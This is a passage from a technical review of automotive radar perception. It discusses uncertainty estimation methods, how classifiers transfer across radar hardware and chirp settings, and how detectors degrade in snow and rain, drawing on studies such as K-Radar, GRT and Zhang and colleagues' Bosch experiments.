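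Kim, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Approximation-Based Trajectory Prediction and Tracking with 4D Radar*, used ten passes to detect and track vehicles in K-Radar, which includes bad weather. They also trained the detector to predict its own noise level σ for each sample, using the loss

L = (error)²/(2σ²) + ½·ln σ²

A large σ reduces the penalty for an error but adds a separate penalty, so the total is lowest when σ matches the detector's typical error on such data. The measure was AMOTA, a tracking score based on missed vehicles, false alarms and confused identities over a range of detection thresholds.

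| Detector and motion prediction | AMOTA |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty methods | 0.492 |
| Detector predicts its noise | 0.515 |
| Detector also averages ten passes | 0.537 |
| Motion prediction also averages ten passes | 0.539 |
| Tracker also uses the spread of the predictions | 0.542 |
| Tracker also uses the spread of the detections | 0.537 |

Most of the gain came before the tracker used any estimate of uncertainty, because averaging and the changed training loss gave better boxes. Giving the tracker the spread of the predictions added 0.003, and giving it the spread of the detections took away 0.005. Kim and colleagues suggest that the tracker did worse because it gave too much weight to uncertainty about the detections. They report tracking scores but no calibration error, so the experiment is good evidence that averaging helps but weak evidence that the spread measures uncertainty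 reliably.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, which tend to disagree on unfamiliar data. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* cites a review that found ensembles to be the best compromise between accuracy and robustness, though they require a lot of computation. Patel and colleagues had ten trained networks in each experiment, but they report the average of the networks' separate results, not the result of combining their predictions. The extra computation is less of a problem than it was in 2021. By the earlier rough estimate for a 2026 radar chip, classifying a hundred objects with the 2019 network would use 1.5% of the chip's rated speed, so ten such networks would use 15%.

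### Measuring evidence in a single pass

Evidential networks aim to express doubt without repetition. Softmax reports only how the classes compare with one another, so a 50:50 split can mean that two classes both fit the patch well or that neither does. An evidential classifier instead outputs an amount of evidence e(k) ≥ 0 for each of K classes. In the usual form,

p(k) = (e(k) + 1)/S and u = K/S, with S = Σ (e(j) + 1)

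where u is the uncertainty. With seven classes and no evidence at all, every class has a probability of 1/7 and u is 1. If the network finds 63 units of evidence for a car and none for anything else, the car's probability is 64/70, or 91%, and u falls to 0.1. An unknown object should produce little evidence for any class, though nothing in the formula forces the network to behave that way.

In *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, Kulkarni and Reddy compared the two approaches on simulated data from a 77 GHz car radar. The networks had to count the vehicles in a small region of the spectrum (none, one or two) and estimate their angles, but not identify the type of object. The ensemble's three networks counted correctly in 92.0% to 93.1% of cases, and the evidential network in 91.0%. The ensemble estimated angles more accurately, coming within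 5° in 87% of cases with one vehicle and 80% with two, compared with 68% and 74% for the evidential network.

They then moved the vehicles to 80 m, just outside the training range, and replaced up to half of the 16 antenna channels with noise. To measure how well each method detected the damaged data, they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged sample gets a higher warning score than an undamaged one. Chance is 0.5. The AUROC was 0.974 to 0.991 for the evidential network and 0.941 to 0.959 for the ensemble.

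These figures look excellent, but a car could not reproduce them. The warning score was

Risk = √(Σ (angle error² + σ²))

summed over the two vehicles, where σ is the uncertainty estimated by the network. The angle error is the difference from the true angle, which is known in a simulation and unknown on the road. A damaged sample can therefore get a high score because the answer is wrong, even if the network expresses no doubt. A more useful result comes from a separate test with distorted signals. There the ensemble's σ, which a car would have, rose from between 4° and 10° on ordinary data to as much as 80° on the worst samples.

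Studies of other radar tasks provide less direct evidence. *ELC (2026)* classifies radar pulses for electronic warfare with an evidential network that can reject doubtful classifications. On synthetic pulses at a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 dB, where the noise is a hundred times as powerful as the signal, this improved recall by up to 46%. That gain is hard to judge without knowing the share of pulses rejected, since a classifier can improve its score by classifying only the easy cases. *Active Domain Adaptation for mmWave-based HAR via Renyi Entropy-based Uncertainty Estimation (2025)* uses an evidential network to recognise human activities from radar, and uses the network's uncertainty to help select recordings from a new setting for further training. Imperfect uncertainty estimates matter less here than in braking, because a badly chosen recording only wastes some labelling work.

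Two studies of human pose, in which a network estimates the positions of a person's joints from radar, check calibration directly. *RadProPoser (2025)* corrects a trained network with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve of any shape. Its calibration error compares the stated coverage of an interval with how often the true value falls inside, so it isn't comparable with the classifier ECEs above. *You Only Flow Once (2026)* includes a harder test that leaves out one environment at a time. The true joint positions fell consistently within the network's 90% regions, while the regions of competing methods were too small. This is a hopeful sign that a radar network's uncertainty estimates can remain accurate in a new place. However, this network locates the joints of a person who is known to be there, whereas a car's classifier must also handle objects that belong to none of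 its classes.

### A set of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction instead replaces the single answer with a set of classes that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction (2026)*, a camera study, describes the procedure. For each example in a separate calibration set, the software calculates 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct class. It sorts these values in ascending order and finds the limit below which 90% of them lie. With 99 examples, the limit is the 90th value. For a new object, the set includes every class whose 1 − p is within the limit.

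If the limit is 0.90, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 10%. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, so the set contains the first two classes. A car could treat the object as a possible pedestrian whenever "pedestrian" is in the set, even if another class is more probable.

The 90% figure holds for any network, however over-confident, because the limit comes from the network's actual results. *Conformal Calibration (2025)*, which deals with wireless systems, states that the only condition is that the calibration and test data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It adds that a poor network produces large sets. For a classifier with seven classes, a set of five would usually contain the right class but be of little use.

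*Beyond Confidence (2025)* develops a version for autonomous driving that can also abstain, and cites lidar and radar failures among its reasons. The method would have the same difficulty as temperature scaling if applied to the 2021 networks. Patches from the second scene are not exchangeable with a calibration set from the first, so the guarantee would not hold there. Even within one scene, the 90% is an average over all objects, so the rate could be 98% for cars and much lower for pedestrians. The guarantee also fails for unknown objects, because no set of the seven classes can contain the right answer.

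## A different radar, or the same radar with different settings

Patel and colleagues changed the scene while using the same radar. If a carmaker switches radar suppliers or reprograms the chirps of its current radar, every spectrum the network receives changes, even on a street where the network's training data was recorded. Researchers have measured the effects of such changes mostly in radar data from people indoors and objects in a laboratory. None of the studies below trained a road-object classifier on one radar and tested it on another while keeping the scenes and labels the same.

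### What a new sensor does to a familiar object

A radar's bandwidth sets the size of its range cells. Hernangómez, Bjelaković and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation across FMCW Radar Configurations Using Margin Disparity Discrepancy*, compared radar settings with bandwidths of 2 GHz and 1 GHz, which give range cells of 7.5 cm and 15 cm. A car 4.5 m long, standing end-on to the radar, would span 60 cells at 2 GHz but 30 at 1 GHz. In the training data of a network trained at 2 GHz, 30 cells correspond to 2.25 m, about the length of a motorbike.

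Software can stretch the 30 cells back to 60, which restores the scale but not the detail. Two reflectors 10 cm apart give separate peaks at 2 GHz but a single peak at 1 GHz, and stretching can't separate them. A 2 GHz recording can be converted to 1 GHz by keeping only half the samples of each chirp, though the result has less signal energy. A carmaker could therefore convert its old labelled recordings when moving to a lower bandwidth, but not to a higher one.

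Raising the carrier frequency stretches the speed axis but doesn't change the range axis. Mueller, Zanca and colleagues (2026) derive this in *A Universal Raw-IQ Radar Encoder for Cross-Sensor Human Sensing* from the formulas for each axis. The wavelength λ appears in the phase change between chirps, 4πvTc/λ, which gives speed, but not in the beat frequency, 2Sd/c, which gives range. In a measurement lasting 16 ms, a leg moving at 2 m/s produces a peak about 13 cells from zero speed at 60 GHz and 16 cells at 77 GHz. The angle axis also stays the same if each radar spaces its receiving antennas half a wavelength apart, because the phase difference 2πl·sin θ/λ then becomes π·sin θ.

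The time between chirps limits the speeds that a radar can measure without ambiguity. The phase must change by no more than half a cycle from one chirp to the next, so the highest measurable speed is λ/(4Tc), where λ is the wavelength and Tc is the time between chirps. At 60 GHz, with 250 microseconds between chirps, the limit is 5 m/s. An object approaching at 6 m/s would appear to be moving away at 4 m/s unless further processing corrected the error.

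The antenna layout determines the width of each peak and the side lobes around it. The mounting height changes the angle of view and the amount of reflection from the ground. The maker's processing then determines which peaks are kept as reflections. The research radar of Zaumseil and colleagues gave about 80 times as many reflections per frame as their production sensors, although the two set-ups differed in much more than processing.

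### Three receivers at different heights

*300 GHz Radar Object Recognition based on Deep Neural Networks* (Sheeny, Wallace and Wang, 2019) describes an early experiment that tested a change of receiver on stationary objects. The prototype radar, from the University of Birmingham, had a bandwidth of 20 GHz, range cells 0.75 cm deep and a beam 1.2° wide. One transmitter and three receivers, mounted at different heights, recorded a bicycle, a trolley, a mannequin, a traffic cone, a traffic sign and a stuffed dog.

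The researchers placed each object on a turntable 3.8 m or 6.3 m from the radar and laid a carpet under the objects to suppress floor reflections. They took a radar image every 4 degrees, with fewer views of the cone, for a total of 2,850 images. A convolutional network classified each image from signal strength alone, without speed information.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
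| Random 70% of images | Remaining 30% | 99.7% |
| Receivers 2 and 3 | Receiver 1 | 98.9% |
| Receivers 1 and 3 | Receiver 2 | 98.4% |
| Receivers 1 and 2 | Receiver 3 | 87.7% |
| Objects at 3.8 m | Objects at 6.3 m | 82.5% |
| Objects at 6.3 m | Objects at 3.8 m | 91.1% |

The random split has the same weakness as a random split of driving frames. Most test images have close neighbours in the training set, as Sheeny and colleagues acknowledge. The receiver tests are only slightly stricter. All three receivers recorded the same objects at the same turntable positions, so the network had trained on nearly the same view from a different height. Even so, it misclassified about 12% of the images from receiver 3, the one closest to the floor, and less than 2% from each of the others. Sheeny and colleagues suspect that the network had learned some features specific to the receiver or its viewpoint.

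Changing the distance is a better substitute for changing the radar. Moving an object from 3.8 m to 6.3 m widens the beam at the object from 8 cm to 13 cm and cuts the returned power to about an eighth. A radar with a smaller antenna and a weaker transmitter would change the image similarly. Accuracy was lower when the test images were the blurred, weak ones taken at 6.3 m.

Pretraining helped in most of these tests. The researchers first trained the network on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military target, then on their own data. Accuracy on receiver 3 rose from 87.7% to 94.1%, and both distance tests improved by more than two points, but accuracy on receiver 1 fell from 98.9% to 95.8%. The gain on receiver 3 is notable because the MSTAR radar works very differently from the laboratory prototype. The evidence is weak, though, because the experiment was small and used only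 one network.

When discussing these tests, Sheeny and colleagues call the network robust to changes of sensor hardware, height, range and orientation, but in their final conclusions they say it is "very challenging" for deep learning to find features with that robustness. The second judgement fits the numbers better. The tests also involved very little variation in sensor hardware, because the three receivers belonged to one radar and shared the same carrier frequency, bandwidth and processing chain.

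Another test placed several objects in the room at once and measured detection by average precision. When the researchers supplied the objects' positions, the network scored 61% at medium distance. In further examples, the score fell to 50% with a CFAR detector and to 35% when the researchers left the laboratory walls in the radar image. The radar was the same throughout, so a change of surroundings lowered the network's score even with an unusually fine sensor.

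### Adapting to new settings without new labels

Recording with a new radar takes much less work than labelling the recordings, so Hernangómez and colleagues tested a method that uses labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one. They used it to recognise human activities, not road objects. Two men took turns standing, waving, walking, boxing, and boxing while walking in front of four 60 GHz radars that recorded simultaneously.

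One radar had half the bandwidth of the others, another took half as many samples per chirp, and a third measured a frame every 50 ms instead of every 32 ms. The researchers cropped and resampled the data so that every input covered the same two seconds, the same 4.8 m and the same range of speeds. This removed the differences in scale and left mainly differences in resolution.

The method, margin disparity discrepancy, uses a feature extractor and two classifiers. The feature extractor is a set of convolutional layers that turns each recording into a list of numbers. Training then has three parts:

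1. The main classifier learns the activities from the labelled recordings of the old setting.
2. A rival classifier, working from the same features, learns to agree with the main classifier on the old setting and to disagree with it on the new one.
3. The feature extractor learns to make the rival fail. Its training signal is the rival's with the sign reversed.

The rival can succeed only if the features indicate which setting a recording came from. Once the features from both settings look alike, a classifier that agrees with the main one on the old data must largely agree with it on the new data too. The main classifier is then more likely to work on the new data, even though none of it is labelled.

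The idea comes from an upper limit on the error in the new setting:

error(new) ≤ error(old) + discrepancy + λ

The discrepancy is the largest value, over all possible rivals, of

disagreement(new) − disagreement(old)

Suppose the main classifier is wrong on 5% of old recordings, and the worst rival classifier disagrees with it on 3% of old recordings and 25% of new ones. The discrepancy is 22 percentage points, so the limit on the main classifier's error on new recordings is 27% plus λ. If training reduces the disagreement on new recordings to 8% and the other figures stay the same, the limit falls to 10% plus λ.

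The full formula also counts a correct classification as a partial error if the right class scores only slightly higher than another. The margin is half the gap between the right class's score and the highest other score. The loss is 0 if the margin is at least a chosen threshold ρ, 1 if another class scores higher, and falls linearly in between. For example, if the right class scores 3 and the others score 1 and 0, the margin is 1, so with ρ = 2 the loss is 0.5. This loss is difficult to train with, so in practice the method uses smoother losses, and the formula is more a guide for training than a guarantee of the result.

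The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier could reach on the two settings. It is large if the same features correspond to walking in one setting and boxing in the other. Measuring λ requires labels from the new setting, which the method is meant to do without. The features can therefore look perfectly aligned even when the classes are mixed up.

Hernangómez and colleagues tested all 12 combinations of an old and a new setting. Accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 92.5% and averaged 89.9%. The six combinations that changed the bandwidth averaged 89.6% and the other six 90.2%, so after adaptation the coarser range cells hardly affected accuracy. Each test set had just over 350 samples, so chance alone could move a single result by a point or two.

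The adaptation's contribution is less certain. The paper compares its results with an accuracy of 50% to 60% for networks without adaptation, but that figure comes from an earlier study that used other recordings. The paper doesn't report accuracy for unadapted networks on its own four settings, or for networks trained with labels from the new setting. Both figures are needed to measure the domain shift and how much of it the method removed.

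The simultaneous recordings also made the task easier than it would be after a change of car radar, because the recordings at both settings contained the same two men, the same movements and the same proportion of each activity. A carmaker's old recordings, by contrast, might come from a city full of cyclists and its new ones from a motorway with none. Making the two sets of features look alike could then give some cars features that the classifier labels as bicycles.

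### A clutter detector on another test vehicle

One transfer test does come from road traffic, but it concerns false reflections, not types of object. In *Tackling Clutter in Radar Data*, Kopp, Kellner and colleagues (2023) trained a network to sort reflections into moving objects, stationary objects and clutter. They count a reflection as clutter if there is no real object at its measured position. Many of these are ghost reflections caused by guardrails and walls, and others arise when the radar's software resolves an ambiguous measurement wrongly.

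They trained it on RadarScenes, which contains about 4.3 hours of driving. The dataset has no clutter labels, so they generated them by rule. A reflection on or very near a labelled moving object counts as a moving object. Any other reflection counts as clutter if its speed over the ground is at least 0.5 m/s, and as stationary if it is slower.

The best network had an average F1 score of 95.03% over the three classes on RadarScenes. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the network's answers for a class that are right and R is the share of that class that it finds. The researchers then tested the network on recordings from their own vehicle, which had a single radar in a different position and orientation. They changed only the period over which they collected reflections, from 300 to 500 ms. The network scored 93.72%, and further training on the new data raised it only to 93.82%.

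That loss is very small, but the average overstates the network's performance. A speed threshold largely defines the stationary class, and the network receives the speed as an input, so it easily scores above 99% on this class. After the further training, it scored 96.2% on clutter and 85.7% on the remaining class of real or ambiguous moving reflections. Kopp and colleagues also describe a change in the mounting and number of sensors, not in the type of radar.

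Mixed training data may have helped. RadarScenes combines data from four mounting positions, and a network trained only on the front left radar scored 94.4% on that radar, no better than the general network's 94.9%. The input format probably helped too. Each reflection's position is in metres and its speed in metres per second, so the numbers mean the same thing when the cell size changes. This gives some support to Ulrich and colleagues' claim that reflections carry over well between radar versions, but their claim was about identifying types of object, and the clutter detector doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a car.

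### A million frames from one type of radar

A different solution is needed for spectra, and the largest attempt so far uses more data. *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* describes GRT, a network trained in 2025 on one million frames (29 hours). The researchers carried the same type of radar by hand through buildings and streets, and also mounted it on a bicycle. They changed its chirps to suit the typical speed, but always used 256 range cells and 64 speed cells.

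| Setting | Frames | Maximum range | Range cell | Maximum speed | Speed cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, by hand | 310,000 | 11.2 m | 4.4 cm | 1.2 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Outdoors, by hand | 372,000 | 22.4 m | 8.8 cm | 1.8 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Bicycle | 333,000 | 22.4 m | 8.8 cm | 8.0 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

The cell sizes can be calculated from the other columns. The same object covers twice as many range cells indoors as outdoors, and a given speed appears almost seven times as many velocity cells away from zero indoors as on the bicycle.

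GRT is a transformer, a type of network that divides its input into pieces and learns how much each piece should influence the others. It first learned to predict occupancy, meaning whether each of about half a million small volumes of space contains something solid. A lidar recording the same scene supplied the answers, so nobody had to label anything by hand. With further training, the network learned other tasks, such as dividing the scene into people, vehicles, structures and five other categories.

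Networks trained on only one setting had a test loss 3% to 6% higher than the network trained on all three. That gain is small given that the pooled network also had about three times as much data. The researchers found that loss falls by about 20% for every tenfold increase in data, so tripling the data should lower it by about 10% if recordings from the other settings were as useful as the setting's own. It fell by only about 3% to 5%. On this rough estimate, a frame recorded with other chirps in another place helps, but clearly less than one from the same setting.

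This comparison doesn't test the network on a setting absent from its training. A test on ColoRadar came closer. This public dataset has 128 range cells and 128 speed cells, a combination GRT had never been trained on. After about 30 minutes of further training on ColoRadar, GRT produced maps with an average error of 0.98 m, measured by Chamfer distance (how far the points on the predicted and true maps lie from their nearest counterparts). Two other networks, trained only on ColoRadar, had errors of 1.19 m and 1.73 m, but their designs also differed from GRT's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the pretraining.

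The same study measured how much information common processing steps remove. Each row shows how much the test loss increased after one change to the input, with the network retrained on the changed input.

| Input | Change in test loss |
|---|---|
| Signal strength without phase | +0.04% (± 0.85) |
| No Fourier transform for speed | +22.5% (± 1.8) |
| One estimated angle in place of the antenna data | +28.0% (± 2.1) |
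| Only cells that pass a CFAR detector | +31.5% (± 2.4) |

By the 20% rule, a tenfold cut in data would raise the loss by 25%, so CFAR filtering did more harm than losing nine-tenths of the recordings would. That strengthens the case for spectra in the dispute between Cozma's and Ulrich's teams, but the task matters. Predicting occupancy depends on weak echoes from floors and walls, which a CFAR detector is likely to discard, while classifying an object that the detector has already found may depend on them much less.

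The researchers estimate that a network like GRT could use about 100 million frames, or 3,000 hours of data. They point out that their dataset contains only one type of radar, so it can test new chirp settings but not new antenna layouts. More frames from the same radar would not change that. All of the data was also recorded in daylight and fair weather.

### Radars kept out of pretraining

In 2026, Mueller and colleagues pretrained one network on recordings from four radar boards, two at 60 GHz and two at 77 GHz. The boards' transmitter-receiver pairs gave 12, 12, eight and four measuring positions. The tasks involved single people at short range, not traffic.

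To combine recordings from the different boards, the researchers placed each one on a common grid of 256 samples per chirp, 128 chirps and 4 by 4 antenna positions. They filled the missing values with zeros, then applied the Fourier transforms. Zero-filling gives all the inputs the same shape and makes the cells finer, but it adds no resolution, and blur and scale still differ between boards.

The network compresses each frame into 256 numbers. During pretraining, which needs no labels, it has to reconstruct six maps of signal strength from these numbers, such as range against speed and speed against angle. The researchers then froze the network and trained only a small classifier on top of it for each task. For the main test, they repeated the pretraining without any recordings from the radar used in the task.

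| Task | All radars in pretraining | Test radar left out |
|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation exercises, new people | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Activities, new people | 93.0% | 87.7% |
| Hand gestures, new people | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Arm gestures, new people | 90.5% | 95.6% |
| Activities and sign language, same people | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Activities and ways of walking, same people | 95.1% | 90.0% |

Leaving out the radar lowered accuracy by at most 5.3 points, and accuracy for arm gestures rose by 5.1 points. A rise that large suggests that some of the losses may also come from chance variation in training rather than the missing radar. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier study of human movements that found that performance fell by about 70% when the radars for pretraining, further training and evaluation all differed.

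The small classifier still learned from labelled recordings made with the test radar, so that radar was not entirely unseen. A carmaker using this approach could reuse the large network but would have to label recordings from each new radar. The study doesn't show how accurate a classifier trained on one board would be on another.

When Mueller and colleagues kept both the radar and the test person out of pretraining, and also kept the person out of the classifier's training, accuracy on activities and ways of walking dropped from 90.0% to 69.3%. A radar network can apparently cope better with a new sensor when it has some labels for it than with a new person when it has none. In traffic, a new model of car could cause the same difficulty as a new person.

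Some of the data preparation would also need to change for a car. The researchers subtract the average over all chirps from each frame, which removes echoes at zero radial speed. If the radar is stationary, this deletes every stationary object, including a stop sign. From a moving car, most stationary objects have some radial speed and would remain, so the step's effect would depend on driving speed. The researchers also scale each frame to the same overall strength. This removes differences in gain between radars, but also absolute echo strength, which had helped Cozma and colleagues distinguish road users.

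The network also needs a lot of computation, about 430 billion operations per frame based on the paper's figures. At 17 frames a second, that is 7.3 trillion operations a second, nearly three-quarters of the rated speed of the 2026 radar chip mentioned earlier.

### Simulated recordings

A simulator could in principle supply labelled spectra for a radar that no one has driven with yet, but some sensor changes need very little simulation. *Bootstrapping Autonomous Driving Radars*, a training method that Wu and colleagues describe in their 2026 review, switches off antennas at random and disturbs their phases so that the network learns to cope with an incomplete antenna row. In his 2020 thesis, *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing*, Sheeny altered the strength, resolution and noise of real images taken at 3.8 m to imitate those taken at 6.3 m.

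Creating whole recordings is more ambitious. Wu and colleagues describe L2RDaS, which generates radar spectra from lidar data to enlarge a training set. It learns from pairs of lidar and real radar recordings, so its output imitates the radar in those pairs. To imitate a new radar, it would first need recordings from that radar, although they would not have to cover every kind of object. The review does not report how accurate networks are when trained on such spectra and tested on real ones. It would be useful to know how many real labelled recordings a thousand simulated ones can replace, measured on real drives with road users.

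### Why public datasets don't settle it

Training on one public driving dataset and testing on another doesn't isolate the effect of changing the radar, because many other things change with it. Wu and colleagues list differences in the processing inside the sensor, the method of generating reflections, the area covered and the labelling rules. The K-Radar dataset contains spectra, while View-of-Delft and TJ4DRadSet contain point clouds, so a network built for K-Radar cannot take the other two as input without conversion. No road dataset in the review combines raw measurements, spectra, point clouds and object labels with several kinds of radar.

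In *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors that combine a camera with radar to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They trained on View-of-Delft and tested on TJ4DRadSet, and vice versa. They report consistent improvements from a training method that alters the brightness patterns of the camera images and teaches the detector to be less sensitive to them. The datasets differ in their radar, among other things, but the method leaves the radar data unchanged, so the improvement is weak evidence about radar differences.

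Wu and colleagues call for tests that separate training and test data by radar, vehicle and city. They also want datasets to include the chirp settings, antenna layout and CFAR parameters, without which nobody can work out why a transfer failed. The network could also use these parameters. Given the bandwidth as an input, it could in principle learn that a car spanning 30 cells of 15 cm at one bandwidth spans 60 cells of 7.5 cm at another.

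### Which changes researchers have tested on road objects

The table covers the studies in this section.

| Change | Test with road objects | Closest other test |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver height | Six objects in a laboratory, classification | – |
| Mounting of the whole radar | Traffic, but only moving, stationary or clutter | – |
| Bandwidth and chirp timing | None that isolates them | Human activities; occupancy maps |
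| Carrier frequency and antenna layout | None that isolates them | Human activities, with labels from the new radar |
| Different radar and processing together | Detection with a camera, in new places | – |

In the most informative missing experiment, a team would mount two radars side by side on one car, so that both recorded the same drives and shared the same labels. Zhang and colleagues' test for domain shift, with one radar as the source and the other as the target, would then measure how much changing the radar alone reduces performance. The Dual Radar dataset, which Wu and colleagues list as containing point clouds from two 4D radars, may allow a version of this experiment for reflections. A version for spectra would need new recordings.

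The team should record confidence as well as accuracy. None of the results above measures whether a network becomes less confident when its radar changes. Patel and colleagues' confidence corrections worked less well after a change of scene, so a carmaker should test an old correction before using it with a new radar.

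## Snow, rain and a change of road

Even with the same radar, a car may drive in weather and on roads that were missing from its detector's training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Bosch applied their domain-shift test, described earlier, to changes in weather and road. They measured detection of sedans and of buses or trucks, but not of pedestrians. On one dataset, a detector trained only on normal-weather data failed almost completely in snow. On another, detectors trained on normal-weather data performed at least as well in rain as detectors trained on rain data.

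### Two datasets and two detectors

| | K-Radar | Bosch-Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Public | Private |
| Radars | One | Five, facing forwards |
| Place | South Korea, one city | Germany, eight cities |
| Weather | Normal, overcast, fog, rain, sleet, light snow, heavy snow | Normal, overcast, rain |
| Recordings (training / test) | 44 / 14 | 1,146 / 312 |
| Frames (training / test) | 27,024 / 7,970 | 180,000 / 65,554 |

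The K-Radar figures use the team's own split, which keeps each recording whole. The official split puts 17,458 frames in training and 17,536 in testing, according to *RAF* (2026), a study of combining sensors. The Bosch recordings cover 27 days, with 19 used for training and eight for testing.

Both detectors work on point clouds. RTNH is the baseline detector published with K-Radar, and SECOND is an older design for lidar. Each divides the space ahead into small boxes, applies convolutions to the boxes that contain points, and flattens the result into a top-down map. From this map, it predicts each vehicle's position, size, direction and class, with a confidence score.

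Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of each detector on K-Radar, one on normal weather and one on a mixture of all seven kinds of weather. Both training sets had 8,764 frames, so the mixed set contained fewer frames of normal weather. They ran every experiment three times and averaged the results.

### Failure in snow

The table gives RTNH's average precision (AP) for sedans in three dimensions.

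| Test weather | Trained in normal weather | Trained in mixed weather |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.94 | 32.27 |
| Overcast | 30.18 | 32.28 |
| Fog | 53.18 | 67.09 |
| Rain | 23.37 | 40.61 |
| Sleet | 21.00 | 53.91 |
| Light snow | 17.84 | 81.72 |
| Heavy snow | 0.00 | 17.75 |

Mixed training greatly improved detection in snow, sleet and rain without reducing performance in normal weather. SECOND also improved with mixed training, from 20.59 to 87.24 in light snow and from 0.76 to 27.05 in heavy snow. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shift hardly depends on the network. The evidence for this is limited, since both detectors apply sparse convolutions to the same points, but the result does make it unlikely that the cause is specific to RTNH.

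Both detectors did worse on buses and trucks. After training in normal weather, they scored zero on these vehicles in heavy snow and sleet, and mixed training raised RTNH's scores only to 2.26 in heavy snow and 10.73 in sleet. Under overcast skies, SECOND scored lower on buses and trucks after mixed training (16.07) than after normal-weather training (26.60). Clouds barely affect radar waves, so this difference probably comes from which large vehicles each training set happened to contain. Some of the other gaps may have similar causes.

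The score of 81.72 in light snow must come from easy recordings, not from snow helping the radar. The test set has only 14 recordings for seven kinds of weather, an average of two per kind. The small spread among the three training runs doesn't show how the detector would score on another snowy street.

### What a score of zero means

The detector's AP in heavy snow was 0.00, but it was 11.03 when Zhang and colleagues compared the boxes only from above, ignoring height. The detector had located some cars horizontally but put them at the wrong height or gave them the wrong vertical size.

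A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. If the boxes have the same size and one is shifted by d along a side of length L,

IoU = (L − d)/(L + d)

K-Radar's official protocol requires an IoU of at least 0.3. For a car 1.5 m high, a box with the right size and horizontal position fails if it is more than about 0.8 m too high or too low. *RadarXFormer* (Sun, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that RTNH's 3D scores on the official split fall as the threshold rises, with scores of 47.4, 15.6 and 0.5 at IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively.

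AP then combines the correct boxes, the missed cars and the false alarms. A simple version sorts the predicted boxes by score. At each correct box, it calculates the share of boxes up to that point that are correct, then averages these shares over all the real cars, counting zero for each missed car. Suppose there are four cars, and the sorted boxes are correct, correct, wrong and correct. The shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, plus 0 for the missed car, so the AP is 69%. If the second box is a metre too high, it becomes a false alarm and the AP falls to 38%, although the detector identified the same cars.

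AP can fall because a network misses a car, misplaces a box, raises a false alarm or assigns the wrong class, so a fall alone doesn't show that the network has begun to confuse cars with trucks. The 22-point drop that Patel and colleagues reported in a new scene was in classification only, so it isn't comparable with RTNH's 64-point gap in light snow.

AP also doesn't measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether the detector became less confident in snow.

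### Rain on German roads

On the Bosch data, the team trained separate detectors on normal, overcast, rainy and mixed weather, with 60,000 frames each. On sedans in normal weather, RTNH trained in rain scored 7.4 points lower in 3D AP than RTNH trained in normal weather. In overcast weather, it scored 7.1 points lower in bird's-eye-view AP than the detector trained in overcast weather. But detectors trained in normal or overcast weather did better in rain than the rain-trained detector, slightly in bird's-eye-view AP and by about six points in 3D AP.

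Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a one-way domain shift, from rain to better weather. The 3D results may have a simpler explanation, which is that the rain-trained detector had poorer training data. It was about seven points behind in normal weather and nearly as far behind, about six points, in rain, where it should have had an advantage. Rain fell on only some of the 19 training days, so the rainy frames probably show fewer streets and less varied traffic. The bird's-eye-view results fit a real domain shift better, because there the rain-trained detector was only slightly behind in rain.

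The team repeated the comparison with 20,000 and 10,000 frames. The gap between rain-trained and other detectors stayed about the same, so they conclude that more data alone may not remove the shift. But if the larger sets mostly added frames from the same rainy days, they added little variety, and the experiment doesn't show whether 50 more rainy days in other cities would narrow the gap.

Mixed training did not help on the Bosch data, and sometimes did worse than training on data from normal or overcast weather. On K-Radar, it had improved performance in rain by 17 points.

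### Why the two datasets disagree

Snow can't explain the disagreement, because the Bosch set contains none. The conflict concerns rain, the only precipitation that the datasets share.

Snow helps explain the worst K-Radar results. Zhang and colleagues found that the average power of the points was much lower in snow than in normal weather, and suggest that ice or snow had covered the sensor. A covering weakens the wave twice, going out and coming back. If it lets through half the power each time, every echo keeps a quarter of its power, whether the object is 10 m or 70 m away. By the radar equation, the maximum distance at which the radar can detect a given object then falls by 29%.

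Rain weakens a radar signal more the farther it travels. If heavy rain removed a fifth of the signal's power every 100 m, the round trip to a car 50 m away would lose a fifth, much less than the three-quarters lost to the covering. The K-Radar experiments extend only 72 m ahead, so a dirty or icy sensor could matter more than the weather in front of it. Drops and flakes also return echoes, which Zhang and colleagues think may have contributed to the losses in rain and sleet.

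Grouping the recordings by measured echo power instead of by weather could test the ice explanation. *RAF* similarly sorts the 58 K-Radar recordings by how much of the camera image is blocked, and finds 21 clean, nine fully blocked and 28 mixed.

#### How the points are selected

A second difference is how the software turns a spectrum into points. For K-Radar, it keeps a fixed percentage of cells with the highest power. Bosch's software uses CFAR-type peak detection, which compares each cell with its neighbours.

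Suppose the software keeps the ten strongest cells, and on a clear day a car fills six of them. In a snow shower, flakes close to the radar fill eight cells with echoes stronger than the car's, so only two of the car's cells are kept. A CFAR detector could reject most of the snow cells, because they lie side by side and raise one another's thresholds, and still detect the car, whose peak stands out from the weak background farther away.

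If a covering on the sensor weakens every object's echo by the same factor, and all the echoes stay above the receiver's noise, the power values fall but their ranking doesn't change, so the software keeps the same cells. A network that has learned how strong a sedan's echo normally is could still fail, though rescaling the power might correct much of the error.

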